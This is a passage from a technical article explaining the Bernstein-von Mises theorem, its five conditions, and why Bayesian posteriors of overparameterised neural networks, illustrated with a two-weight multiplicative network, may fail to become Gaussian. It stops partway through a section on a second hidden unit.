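# Why the posterior of a deep neural network may not become Gaussian as data grow

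## The theorem and its conditions

Bayesian inference describes an analyst's knowledge of an unknown quantity by a probability distribution and revises that distribution as data arrive. Under the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, the revised distribution for a well-behaved model approaches a narrow Gaussian (the bell curve, or its many-dimensional version) as the amount of data grows, and the effect of the analyst's starting opinion disappears.

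A neural network is a statistical model whose unknown parameters are its weights. A common way to estimate a trained network's uncertainty is to fit a Gaussian around its weights. This theorem is used to justify that step, but deep networks violate several of the theorem's conditions.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions for the data, written p(x | θ), with one distribution for each value of a parameter θ. The parameter may be a single number, such as a coin's chance of heads, or a list of d numbers, such as all the weights of a neural network.

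The *prior* π(θ) is a probability distribution over θ chosen before seeing the data. The *likelihood* is the probability the model assigns to the observed data, viewed as a function of θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and gives the *posterior*, the distribution over θ after n observations:

π(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) = π(θ) · p(x₁ | θ) · … · p(xₙ | θ) / Z

The constant Z makes the whole thing integrate to one.

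Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, and the prior on θ, the probability of heads, is uniform between 0 and 1. The posterior is then a Beta(61, 41) distribution, with density proportional to θ⁶⁰(1 − θ)⁴⁰. Its mean is 61/102, or about 0.598, and its standard deviation is about 0.0483. It peaks at 0.6, which is also the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the value of θ that makes the observed tosses most probable.

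One more ingredient is needed, a measure of how much a single observation reveals about θ. Take the logarithm of the likelihood of one observation, average it over data from the model, and look at how sharply the resulting curve bends at its top. That curvature is the *Fisher information* I(θ):

I(θ) = −E[ second derivative of log p(x | θ) with respect to θ ]

With d parameters, the Fisher information is a d × d matrix with one entry for each pair of parameters. For one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability θ, it equals 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 for a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. The same number of tosses therefore gives a much more precise estimate of θ for the second coin.

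### The statement

Let θ₀ be the true parameter, θ̂ₙ the maximum likelihood estimate from n independent observations, and N(m, C) the Gaussian with mean m and covariance C. Under the conditions listed further on,

sup over B of | Posterior(θ in B) − N(θ̂ₙ, I(θ₀)⁻¹/n)(B) | → 0 as n → ∞

Here B ranges over all regions of parameter space, and the convergence is in probability over data drawn from the true distribution. The left side is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same region. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

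This is a demanding sense of closeness, because two distributions can shrink to the same point while staying at distance 1 from each other, if one shrinks much faster. Here both shrink towards θ₀ at the rate 1/√n, so the theorem is about the posterior's shape relative to a width that goes to zero. The prior does not appear in the limit.

For the coin, the Gaussian has mean 0.600 and standard deviation √(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.0490, using the estimate 0.6 in place of the unknown θ₀. The table shows the same coin at three sample sizes, each with 60% heads.

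| Tosses | Posterior mean | Posterior s.d. | Gaussian mean | Gaussian s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.583 | 0.137 | 0.600 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 0.598 | 0.0483 | 0.600 | 0.0490 |
| 10,000 | 0.59998 | 0.004898 | 0.60000 | 0.004899 |

The prior's influence also fades. With a Beta(10, 10) prior, which expresses a firm belief that the coin is roughly fair, the posterior mean after 100 tosses is 0.583, about a third of a standard deviation from the posterior mean under the uniform prior. After 10,000 tosses the gap is around 4% of a standard deviation.

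Statisticians care about the theorem largely because it connects Bayesian and frequentist inference. A Bayesian *credible set* is a region holding, say, 95% of the posterior probability. A frequentist *confidence set* comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) explain in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that the theorem is the basis for treating credible sets as confidence sets.

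The earliest results of this kind are traced to Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1820. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Bernstein-von Mises theorem*, Sergei Bernstein proved a related but different result in 1917, about the posterior given only the average of the observations, and Richard von Mises extended it in 1931 to posteriors given finitely many smooth summaries of the data. Lucien Le Cam used the present name in 1953 and proved the theorem in greater generality.

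### Why it holds

The proof zooms in on a window around θ₀ whose width is of order 1/√n. Write θ = θ₀ + h/√n, so that h measures position inside the window, and expand the log-likelihood of all n observations to second order:

log-likelihood(θ₀ + h/√n) − log-likelihood(θ₀) ≈ hᵀΔₙ − ½ hᵀ I(θ₀) h

The vector Δₙ is the sum of the n log-likelihood gradients at θ₀, divided by √n, and by the central limit theorem it converges in distribution to a Gaussian with fixed covariance. The second derivatives sum to roughly −n I(θ₀), and the factor 1/n from squaring h/√n cancels the n. The remainder is a sum of n terms, each of order (h/√n)³, so it shrinks like 1/√n. The log-likelihood is therefore approximately quadratic in h, and its exponential is approximately Gaussian. Completing the square gives the centre as I(θ₀)⁻¹Δₙ, which equals the value of h at the maximum likelihood estimate up to a vanishing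 error.

In the coin example, the quadratic expansion is accurate near the peak and poor far from it. Differences in log-density are in *nats*, units of natural logarithm, so a point 10 nats below another has e⁻¹⁰ times its density. At θ = 0.5 the log-likelihood is 2.01 nats below its peak, and the quadratic gives 2.08. At θ = 0.9 the true drop is 31.1 nats, but the quadratic gives only 18.8. This error hardly matters, because the density there is a negligible fraction of its peak with either value.

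That last remark needs a proof, since parameters far from θ₀ could still hold a lot of probability between them. The standard method uses a sequence of statistical tests, which are rules for choosing, from the data, between "the parameter is θ₀" and "the parameter is at least ε away", with both kinds of error going to zero. For the coin, one such rule checks whether the fraction of heads lies within ε/2 of θ₀. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that if such tests exist and the model is smooth near the centre, there are also stronger tests whose errors shrink exponentially in n times the squared distance (up to a cap). The posterior probability outside a slightly widened window then goes to zero. They also show that the tests exist whenever the parameter set is closed and bounded, the best parameter is unique and the model varies continuously.

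A continuous prior is almost constant inside a window this narrow, so it multiplies the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule by almost the same number and approximately cancels.

### The five conditions

*The Semiparametric Bernstein–von Mises Theorem* (Bickel and Kleijn, 2012) gives a compact modern statement of the theorem for independent observations from one distribution. Its assumptions, slightly regrouped, are:

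1. The model contains the true distribution of the data, at a parameter value in the interior of the allowed set.
2. The best parameter is unique, and the data can tell it apart from every parameter a fixed distance away.
3. The log-likelihood is smooth near the best parameter, and the Fisher information matrix there is invertible.
4. The prior density is continuous and positive at the best parameter.
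5. The number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow.

A *regular* model has one best parameter and an invertible Fisher information matrix there. A *singular* model lacks one or both.

**Condition 1** is the least important to the Gaussian limit. It fails when no parameter reproduces the true distribution, in which case the model is *misspecified*. The best parameter θ* is then the one closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average amount by which the model's log-likelihood falls short of the true distribution's. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that, under conditions much like the original ones, the posterior still becomes Gaussian around the maximum likelihood estimate. Its covariance is H⁻¹/n, where H is the curvature at θ* of the expected log-likelihood, with the expectation taken over the true distribution rather than the model's.

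The posterior no longer has the right width. Let G be the average, over the real data, of the gradient times its own transpose. The maximum likelihood estimate scatters around θ* with covariance H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n, called the "sandwich" covariance. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, notes that H and G agree at the best parameter when the model is correct. When the model is wrong, they usually differ. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and unknown mean, but the data have variance σ². The 95% credible interval has half-width 1.96/√n whatever σ is. It contains the true mean only about 67% of the time if σ² = 4, and more than 99.9% of the time if σ² = ¼.

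Misspecification leaves the posterior's limiting shape Gaussian only if the posterior first concentrates at θ*. Bochkina describes simulations in which the posterior does not. When the set of distributions in the model is not convex, the posterior can drift towards a mixture of several of them that fits better than any single one.

The other half of condition 1, that the true value is an interior point, matters more directly. Suppose the analyst rules out any θ above 0.5 and the coin is exactly fair. The window around 0.5 then has only a left side, and the posterior tends to a Gaussian truncated at the boundary.

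**Condition 2** fails if two parameter values give the same distribution. Suppose the chance of heads is θ², with θ between −1 and 1. After many tosses of the 60% coin, the posterior has two equal peaks, at 0.775 and −0.775, and more data will not remove either. This failure is mild because each peak is still Gaussian on its own. Swapping two hidden neurons in a network produces the same kind of failure. The failure is more severe when a continuous set of parameters fits equally well, because the posterior then has no isolated peaks. The low-loss curves that experimenters have found between separately trained image classifiers are some evidence that networks have such sets.

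**Condition 3** has two parts. One is smoothness, which fails, for example, when the data are uniform between 0 and an unknown θ. The likelihood is zero for any θ below the largest observation M and falls as θ⁻ⁿ above it, so the posterior jumps up from zero at M and then decays almost exponentially over a distance of about M/n. It is not Gaussian at any sample size, and its width shrinks like 1/n, much faster than 1/√n.

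The one-parameter version of the theorem in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics requires two continuous derivatives of the log-likelihood, and later versions need only one. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) drops the smoothness requirement on individual log-likelihoods, provided they are concave in θ and their average has a well-behaved second derivative at the best parameter. This is little help with deep networks, whose log-likelihoods are not concave in the weights.

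The requirement that the Fisher information matrix be invertible is the more serious one for networks. If the matrix has a zero eigenvalue, the quadratic approximation to the log-likelihood is flat along some direction and its exponential has an infinite integral, so the limiting Gaussian does not exist. The posterior's behavior along that direction depends on higher-order terms and on the prior. The smallest example is a network with two weights multiplied together.

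**Condition 4** is a formality for the priors in common use. If a prior has zero density on a region, the posterior also has zero density there, however much data arrive. For example, if the prior for a coin's chance of heads is uniform on 0 to 0.5 and the true chance is 0.6, the posterior after n tosses concentrates just below 0.5, and its density falls off exponentially over a distance of about 2.5/n. Brunel treats this situation in general and finds that the posterior needs a different rescaling from the usual √n. A subtler case is a prior whose density falls to zero exactly at the true value, in proportion to the distance from it. The limit of the rescaled posterior is then a Gaussian multiplied by |h|, which is zero at the true value.

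**Condition 5** is easy to miss because the classical statement fixes d at the outset. Bickel and Kleijn point to examples by David Freedman in which the Gaussian limit fails for models with infinitely many parameters. With finitely many, the quadratic expansion needs a sample much larger than the parameter count, as Lee, Choi and Chae (2025) remark about their own version of the theorem in *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem*. Regression models show how much larger the sample must be. Many networks do not meet this requirement because they have more weights than training examples.

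*Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) names a correct model, a fixed parameter count and a positive definite Fisher information as assumptions that modern deep learning may not satisfy. It also reports a result that looks like a direct violation of the theorem. In a network predicting a chemical property of molecules, the average standard deviation of the output weights rose from 0.05 with 1% of the training data to 0.11 with 20%, whereas under the theorem it should shrink. This is weak evidence, because the figures describe a variational approximation, a simple Gaussian with independent weights that an optimiser fits to the posterior, and the layers feeding those weights also changed as the data grew.

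### From training loss to posterior density

People who train networks talk about losses, not posteriors, but for the usual losses the conversion is exact. A classifier's cross-entropy loss is the average, over n training examples, of minus the log of the probability the network gave to the correct label. That is minus the log-likelihood, divided by n. Weight decay, the common penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared weights, corresponds in the same way to a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/(nλ) for each weight. Call the total L(θ), the mean regularised loss. Then

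log posterior density(θ) = −n · L(θ) + constant

A *mode*, a local peak of the posterior density, is therefore a local minimum of the regularised loss.

Because the mean loss is multiplied by n in the log posterior, two networks with nearly the same loss can have vastly different posterior densities. With 50,000 training examples, a rise of 0.01 in mean loss, which few practitioners would notice on a training curve, lowers the log density by 500 nats, so the density falls by a factor of about 10²¹⁷. Even a rise of 0.0002 lowers the log density by 10 nats, which reduces the density by a factor of about 22,000.

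However, a region of low density can still hold much of the probability, because probability is density times volume, and in many dimensions there is far more volume away from a peak than near it. A typical draw from a d-dimensional Gaussian has a log density about d/2 nats below the peak, so with 1,000 weights a drop of 500 nats is normal. A drop is informative when it occurs on a path between two typical points, or when it greatly exceeds d/2 nats.

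The conversion also depends on the loss. For squared error with Gaussian noise of variance σ², raising the mean squared error by δ lowers the log-likelihood by nδ/(2σ²) nats, so the posterior is steeper when the assumed noise is smaller. A fixed λ corresponds to a prior that tightens as n grows, so λ must shrink like 1/n to keep the prior fixed, as the theorem assumes.

Some losses are not log-likelihoods at all. One can still exponentiate them and obtain a *generalised posterior*, and Miller (2019), in *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors*, proves a Bernstein-von Mises theorem for anything of the form exp(−n fₙ(θ)) π(θ), with no probability model behind fₙ and not even any data. Besides a prior that is continuous and positive at the limit point, he needs two things:

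- Near its minimum θₙ, the function fₙ equals a quadratic with a positive definite matrix Hₙ, plus an error of at most a constant times the cubed distance. The matrices Hₙ settle to a positive definite limit H, and the same constant works for all large n.
- Outside any ball around θₙ, however small, fₙ exceeds its minimum by a gap that does not shrink to zero as n grows.

The posterior then approaches a Gaussian centred at θₙ with covariance H⁻¹/n. This may be the most useful form of the theorem for neural networks, because both requirements are about the shape of the loss surface, which experimenters can probe. A connected valley of near-minimal loss violates the second requirement.

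Miller's theorem also justifies the *Laplace approximation*, a Gaussian fitted at one mode from the curvature there. The same fit gives an estimate of the normalising constant Z:

Z ≈ exp(−n fₙ(θₙ)) · π(θₙ) · (2π/n)^(d/2) / √det H

For the coin with 60 heads in 100 tosses, the Laplace estimate is 0.7% too high. One can compute a Laplace approximation at any mode where the curvature matrix is positive definite, even if the theorem's conditions don't hold. The approximation then describes the posterior near that mode, but doesn't determine how much of the posterior lies there. The power d/2 in the formula is specific to regular models, and a smaller number can replace it in singular ones.

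## Logistic and linear regression

Logistic regression is a neural network classifier without the hidden layers. If the model is correct, the number of parameters stays fixed and the inputs vary in every direction, it meets all five conditions, and the Gaussian is reliable once there are enough data. Each input is a list x of d numbers, the parameter θ is a list of d weights, and the model gives the label 1 a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), where t = xᵀθ is the input's score. The log-likelihood of one example with label y, either 0 or 1, is

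y·t − log(1 + eᵗ)

The label appears only in a term that is linear in θ, so it vanishes on differentiating twice. The second derivative with respect to t is −p(1 − p), which is negative at every score. The mean loss over n examples therefore has the second-derivative matrix

H(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

For any direction u, the curvature uᵀHu is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(xᵢᵀu)² over the data. It is never negative, and it is zero only if u is perpendicular to every input. When the inputs span all d dimensions, the log-likelihood is therefore strictly concave and has at most one peak.

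The likelihood in logistic regression may have no maximum. If some θ puts every example on the correct side of the decision boundary, doubling θ always raises the likelihood, so no finite θ maximizes it. Such a θ always exists when the inputs are linearly independent, because the scores can then take any values. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior has exactly one mode whatever the data, because the log density of the prior is strictly concave.

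Concavity also replaces the statistical tests that the general proof uses to rule out distant parameters. If the rescaled log-likelihood is close to the right quadratic inside some ball around θ₀, it has fallen by a given amount at the edge of the ball. Concavity forces it to keep falling at least as fast outside, so the probability there decays exponentially. Brunel's 2026 theorem for log-concave posteriors uses this argument. It assumes a fixed d, a well-behaved average log-likelihood, a log-concave prior and a gradient with finite variance. For example, suppose the data have density ½e^(−|x − θ|) around an unknown centre θ. Each observation's log-likelihood has a corner at θ = x, but the average is smooth and has curvature 1 at the true centre, so the posterior approaches a Gaussian of variance 1/n around the sample median.

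The coin is a logistic regression with a single input that always equals 1, and θ is then the log-odds of heads. With 60 heads in 100 tosses and a flat prior on θ, the peak is at log 1.5 ≈ 0.405 and the Gaussian's standard deviation is 1/√24 ≈ 0.204. Katsevich (2023), in *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions*, derives the leading part of the total variation distance between a posterior and its Laplace approximation. With one parameter it is

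(1/12) · |V‴| / (V″)^(3/2) · E|Z|³

where V is minus the log posterior, the derivatives are at the peak, and Z is a standard Gaussian, for which E|Z|³ ≈ 1.6. For the coin V″ = 24 and V‴ = −4.8, and the formula gives about 0.005. With 10,000 tosses it gives about 0.0005. The error falls like 1/√n.

### How many parameters the data can support

The constant in front of 1/√n matters when there are many parameters, because it grows with the number of parameters d. Measured in units set by the curvature, a typical draw from a d-dimensional posterior lies about √(d/n) from the peak. The cubic term that the quadratic approximation leaves out can therefore be as large as n · (d/n)^(3/2) = √(d³/n). Earlier proofs controlled this worst case and so needed d³/n to be small. Spokoiny (2013), in *Bernstein - von Mises Theorem for growing parameter dimension*, obtained that condition for smooth parametric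 families in general. Statisticians already knew that, in several kinds of model, a small d²/n was enough for the maximum likelihood estimate itself to be approximately normal.

*Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* (Katsevich, 2024) closed this gap for generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic and Poisson regression. The proof compares the slopes of the posterior and the Gaussian instead of their heights, and averages over the Gaussian instead of taking the worst direction. Let δ be the relative rate at which the curvature changes away from the peak. At distance √(d/n) from the peak, the curvature has changed by at most δ√(d/n), so the true slope of the mean loss differs from the Gaussian's by at most about δ·d/n. The posterior is strongly log-concave near the peak, so the log-Sobolev inequality bounds the total variation distance by about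 √n times the average slope error, which is at most about δ·d/√n.

That bound covers the Laplace approximation. To reach the theorem's Gaussian, Katsevich also discards the prior and replaces the curvature at the estimate with the Fisher information at the truth. Discarding the prior adds little error if the slope of its log density is small compared with √n. The replacement adds an error of up to another d/√n. The theorem therefore holds when n is much larger than d², up to the model-dependent coefficient δ.

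For logistic regression with Gaussian inputs and a true weight vector of bounded length, δ stays bounded, and d²/n → 0 is enough for the posterior to become Gaussian. In other models δ grows with d. When the parameter is a list of d + 1 category probabilities, δ is one over the square root of the smallest probability. If the categories are equally likely, n must be much larger than d³, whereas the earlier result for the same model needed n much larger than d⁴.

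| Parameters d | Observations n | d²/n | d³/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 269,722 (ResNet-20) | 50,000 | 1.45 million | 392 billion |

The last row is a small image classifier with 20 layers. It has 267,696 weights in its convolutional filters, 650 in its output layer and 1,376 in its normalisation layers, assuming its shortcut connections have no weights. The 50,000 images are the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Lowering d²/n to 0.01, as in the first row, would take about 7 trillion images. The bound d/√n is about 1,200 here, which gives no information because a total variation distance never exceeds 1. Katsevich's proof also relies on a convex loss, and the network's loss is not convex.

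None of this proves that the network's posterior is far from Gaussian. The condition on d² is sufficient but not necessary, and a model can miss it by any margin and still have the Gaussian limit. For example, linear regression has a quadratic log-likelihood, so δ is zero and only the prior can keep the posterior from becoming Gaussian. Bontemps (2010), in *Bernstein-von Mises Theorems for Gaussian Regression with increasing number of regressors*, proves the theorem with as many regressors as observations, provided the prior is wide enough.

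A short calculation shows how wide the prior must be. Suppose the noise has variance σ² and the prior gives each of the k independent directions of the fitted values variance τ². The posterior variance in each direction is then σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²), a fraction of about σ²/τ² below the theorem's σ². Over k directions the total discrepancy is of order √k · σ²/τ². With k = n = 10,000 and τ = 10σ, the discrepancy is about 1, and the Gaussian limit fails. With τ = 100σ it is about 0.01, even though d²/n is 10,000.

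Whether d² ≪ n is also necessary depends on the Gaussian and the model. It is necessary for the Laplace approximation in at least one case, logistic regression with the random log-likelihood replaced by its average over data. The revised version of Katsevich's 2023 paper shows that the distance between the posterior and the approximation is then at least a constant times d/√n when d²/n is small, so the error vanishes only if d²/n does. Simulations with random data indicate the same scaling. Katsevich's 2024 paper left open whether the condition is necessary for the theorem's Gaussian in logistic regression. That Gaussian may differ from the Laplace approximation by order d/√n, and in principle this difference could cancel the Laplace error.

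Some models need more than d² ≪ n. Panov and Spokoiny (2013), in *Finite Sample Bernstein – von Mises Theorem for Semiparametric Problems*, divide n counts into d equal blocks, give each block its own Poisson rate, and study the average of the d log-rates when every true rate is 1/d. The theorem fails if d³/n does not go to zero. In the third row of the table, d = 100 and n = 1,000,000, so each block has 10,000 counts and about 100 events. The posterior for each block's log-rate has a standard deviation of about 0.1 and a mean about 0.005 above the maximum likelihood estimate. Averaging over 100 blocks shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01 but leaves the shift at 0.005. The posterior for the average is therefore centred half a standard deviation from the theorem's Gaussian, a total variation distance of about 0.2, even though d²/n is only 0.01. The shift arises because the maximum likelihood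 estimate is biased downwards by the same 0.005, so the posterior is better centred than the Gaussian.

The Laplace approximation is more accurate for some summaries of a posterior than these rates suggest. Its leading error is an odd cubic function around the peak, so it cancels for anything symmetric about the peak, such as the probability of an ellipsoid centred there. Katsevich obtains an error of order d²/n for such quantities instead of d/√n, up to model-dependent factors. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, these orders are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants.

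Katsevich also notes that a stronger Gaussian prior tends to make the Laplace approximation more accurate, because it adds curvature without changing the third derivatives. Such a prior makes the posterior more Gaussian but moves it away from the limit in the theorem.

### More parameters than data

Linear regression with d > n shows this separation exactly. Let y = Xθ + noise, where X is the n × d matrix of inputs and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², and give every weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ². The log posterior is

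−‖y − Xθ‖²/(2σ²) − ‖θ‖²/(2τ²) + constant

Both terms are quadratic in θ, so the posterior is exactly Gaussian at every sample size, including n = 1. Its covariance and mean are

C = (XᵀX/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹ and m = C Xᵀy/σ²

where I here is the identity matrix. Along an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue s², the posterior variance is 1/(s²/σ² + 1/τ²). The matrix XᵀX has rank at most n, so at least d − n of its eigenvalues are zero. In those directions the posterior has mean 0 and variance τ², exactly like the prior.

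The smallest case has two weights and one observation. Let y = θ₁ + θ₂ + noise, with noise standard deviation σ = 0.1 and prior standard deviation τ = 1, and suppose y = 1. The posterior mean is (0.4975, 0.4975). The sum θ₁ + θ₂ has a posterior standard deviation of 0.0998, down from 1.41 under the prior, while the difference θ₁ − θ₂ still has a standard deviation of 1.41. Each weight on its own remains uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.71, and the correlation between them is −0.99. Observing the same sum 10,000 times would cut its standard deviation to 0.001 but would not change the posterior of the difference.

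The Gaussian in the theorem is undefined here because every pair with θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 maximises the likelihood, which leaves no single estimate for its mean, and XᵀX has no inverse to give its covariance. The posterior is Gaussian only because the prior was. With a uniform prior on [−1, 1]², the posterior would spread almost evenly along the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Sampled weights in small neural networks can similarly keep the shape of their prior.

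The prior's scale matters as much as its shape. Doubling τ doubles the posterior standard deviation in every direction that the data do not constrain. With 100 such directions, the total variation distance between the posteriors for τ and 2τ is above 0.9999, although both are Gaussian and use the same data. Under the theorem, that distance would go to zero as the data grow.

If d stays fixed while n grows and the inputs vary, n eventually passes d, the untouched directions disappear and the theorem applies. Some untouched directions always remain if d grows with n and stays larger.

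A similar result holds beyond linear models when the prior is Gaussian. *Accuracy of Gaussian approximation in nonparametric Bernstein – von Mises Theorem* (2019) shows that the posterior can be nearly normal even with very many parameters, with a mean and covariance based on the *penalised* maximum likelihood estimate, which includes the prior's quadratic penalty. This requires a small effective dimension, which is roughly the sum, over all directions, of the share of posterior precision that comes from the data. In the two-weight example the shares are 200/201 and 0, so the effective dimension is about 1. For a large network it may be far below the number of weights, which is another reason the ResNet-20 row does not prove that the Gaussian approximation fails.

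When d grows in proportion to n, the prior still affects the posterior even in the informative directions. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, reports that, under some assumptions on the prior, the distance between a posterior draw and the true coefficients settles at a constant that depends on the prior and the noise. *Characterizing Finite-Dimensional Posterior Marginals in High-Dimensional GLMs via Leave-One-Out* (2026) finds that the posterior for a few chosen coefficients in this regime is a "Gaussian tilt" of the prior, meaning the prior density multiplied by a Gaussian factor. This posterior is therefore Gaussian if the prior is Gaussian, but it can have two humps if the prior does.

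A Gaussian limit can still hold when d is larger than n if most coefficients are exactly zero and the prior allows for that. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for sparse generalized linear models* (2026) proves such a limit for models that include logistic regression. The posterior concentrates on the correct set of nonzero coefficients, becomes Gaussian on those, and puts a point mass at zero on the rest. The number of nonzero coefficients, rather than d, then has to be small relative to n. The Gaussian prior that corresponds to weight decay gives zero probability to a coefficient being exactly zero, so this result does not carry over to networks trained in the usual way.

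## A network whose two weights are multiplied

In the regression y = θ₁ + θ₂ + noise, the weights that fit equally well lie on a straight line, and a Gaussian prior is enough to make the posterior Gaussian. Multiplying the weights instead of adding them bends that line, and a Gaussian prior no longer helps. The model is

y = a·b·x + noise

where x is a single number and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². This is the smallest neural network with a hidden layer. Weight a carries the input to one hidden unit, weight b carries the unit's value to the output, and the unit applies no nonlinear function. The network can only compute straight lines through the origin, with slope ab, so it is over-parameterised in the sense that it has two weights for a function that one number pins down.

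Suppose the true slope is β and the inputs have mean square 1. The expected log-likelihood of one observation at (a, b) then lies below its best value by

K(a, b) = (ab − β)²/(2σ²)

If β is not zero, K vanishes exactly on the hyperbola ab = β, which has two branches. For β = 1, one branch passes through (1, 1) and the other through (−1, −1). Doubling a and halving b moves the weights along a branch without changing the function. Flipping both signs moves them to the other branch.

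Both requirements of a regular model fail. There is no single best parameter, and the Fisher information matrix

I(a, b) = (1/σ²) · [ b², ab ; ab, a² ]

has determinant zero at every point of the plane, not only on the hyperbola. Its flat direction is (a, −b), along which the product ab stays constant to first order.

### Collapse onto a curve

The likelihood depends on the weights only through the product u = ab. As a function of u it is exactly Gaussian, proportional to exp(−n(u − û)²/(2σ²)), where û is the ordinary least-squares slope. To find the posterior, replace the variables (a, b) by (a, u). For a fixed a, we have b = u/a, so a small step du in the product corresponds to a step du/|a| in b. The posterior density of a and u together is therefore proportional to

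[ π(a, u/a) / |a| ] · exp(−n(u − û)²/(2σ²))

As n grows, the exponential narrows to a spike of width σ/√n, and û tends to β. The factor in square brackets doesn't depend on n, so it settles at its value for u = β. In the limit b equals β/a, and

density of a ∝ π(a, β/a) / |a|

The factor 1/|a| measures the valley's thickness in the b direction. For a given a, the values of b that keep the product within δ of β span a distance of 2δ/|a|, so the valley is thinner where |a| is large.

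With independent Gaussian priors of standard deviation τ, the limiting posterior density of a is proportional to exp(−(a² + β²/a²)/(2τ²))/|a|. For β = 1 and τ = 1, it has two peaks, at a = 0.79 and a = −0.79, and falls to zero between them. The standard deviation of a is 1.20, its correlation with b is 0.70, and |a| lies between 0.44 and 2.27 with 95% probability. More observations would not narrow that range, but doubling τ widens it to between 0.27 and about 3.7. The posterior therefore never becomes a point or a Gaussian, and it depends on the prior however much data there are.

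Only the ratio n/σ² enters these formulas, so cutting the noise variance tenfold has the same effect as collecting ten times the data. Work on nearly noiseless measurements therefore reaches the same conclusion. *Manifold lifting* (2020), a paper on sampling from such posteriors, notes that the posterior need not shrink to a point as the noise vanishes if several parameter values predict the same observations. *How natural are Froggatt-Nielsen Models?* (2026) studies particle-physics models with more parameters than observables. It takes the experimental uncertainties to zero and integrates over the directions perpendicular to the best-fit surface, which gives a density on that surface in the same way as the substitution above.

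*The prior can generally only be understood* (2017) argues that the prior along such a surface needs particular care, because more data will not correct it. Its example is a Gaussian process, a model for random functions. The data can determine the product of the process's variance and a power of its inverse length scale, but not each factor. A prior that penalises short length scales then leaves almost no posterior probability for small variances, which the analyst may not have intended.

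For neural networks, *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) makes the same point about the theorem, that when the Fisher information is singular, the posterior does not "forget" the prior along the unidentified directions. The paper also gives the total variance of the d weights of a linear network under a Gaussian prior as dτ². This is too low for the smallest network, which has two weights. With β = 1 and τ = 1, the formula gives 2, but the exact total is 2.86 because two small weights cannot have a product of 1. The relative error shrinks as the hidden layer widens.

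The limiting density also depends on how one takes the limit. For networks with spare units, Rügamer conditions the posterior on lying within a distance ε of the solution set and lets ε go to zero. Each stretch of the set then has a weight equal to its length times the prior density. If the data grow instead, the posterior is narrower around some parts of the set than others, which multiplies the weight by 1/√(a² + b²). Compared with Bayes' rule, Rügamer's limit therefore puts 46% too much density at (2, ½) relative to (1, 1).

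At any finite n, the Gaussian prior slightly favors the two points of the hyperbola where the weights have equal size, because a² + b² is smallest there. For β = 1 the posterior therefore has two isolated modes, very near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a Laplace approximation exists at each. With n = 100, σ² = 0.1 and τ = 1, the Gaussian at (1, 1) has a standard deviation of 0.022 across the valley and 0.71 along it. But the valley curves away from the Gaussian's straight long axis. One standard deviation along that axis is the point (1.5, 0.5), where the product is 0.75 and the log-likelihood is 31 nats lower than on the valley floor. The Gaussian's log density drops by only half a nat there. With 10,000 observations, the log-likelihood at that point is about 3,100 nats lower, so extra data make the approximation worse, and its total variation distance from the posterior tends to 1.

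### The barrier between the branches

If β = 1, σ² = 0.1 and n = 100 as before, and the estimated slope is exactly 1, the log-likelihood at (a, b) is 500(1 − ab)² nats below its value on the hyperbola ab = 1. It is therefore 500 nats lower at the origin and at every other point where a = 0. Any path from the positive branch to the negative one has to cross a = 0, so the log-likelihood must drop by at least 500 nats and the mean squared error must rise from 0.1 to at least 1.1.

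A Gaussian prior lowers the barrier a little, because its density is highest at the origin. The drop in log posterior density from a mode to the origin is

(n/(2σ²)) · (β − σ²/(nτ²))²

provided the bracket is positive. This is 499 nats for τ = 1 and 180 nats for τ = 0.05. At τ ≈ 0.032 the bracket reaches zero and the two modes merge at the origin. The prior joins the branches only by pulling the fitted slope towards zero, and at τ = 0.05 the slope at the mode is already down to 0.6.

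Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, plot the log posterior of networks with one input, one hidden unit and one output, for several activation functions and prior widths. Their plots also show that the prior can link regions that look disconnected. They add that modes are rarely strictly disconnected, since the density between them is tiny but not zero. In practice, though, a sampling algorithm that moves in small steps cannot cross a region where the log density is 500 nats lower.

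The barrier also depends on the slope. At this noise level it is about 5nβ² nats, so with β = 0.05 it is only 1.25 nats at n = 100 and reaches 10 nats at n = 800. Until then the posterior looks much as it would if the true slope were zero.

### A second hidden unit

Adding one more hidden unit gives

y = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)·x + noise

The vector w₁ = (a₁, a₂) contains the weights into the two units, and w₂ = (b₁, b₂) contains the weights out of them. The slope is the inner product of w₁ and w₂. The networks with w₁ = w₂ = (1, 0) and w₁ = w₂ = (−1, 0) both have slope 1. In both, only unit 1 contributes to the slope, because unit 2's weights are zero.

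On the straight line between them, w₁ and w₂ both equal (1 − 2s, 0), with s running from 0 to 1. The slope is (1 − 2s)², which is zero at the midpoint, so the path crosses the same 500-nat barrier. Now rotate both vectors together instead:

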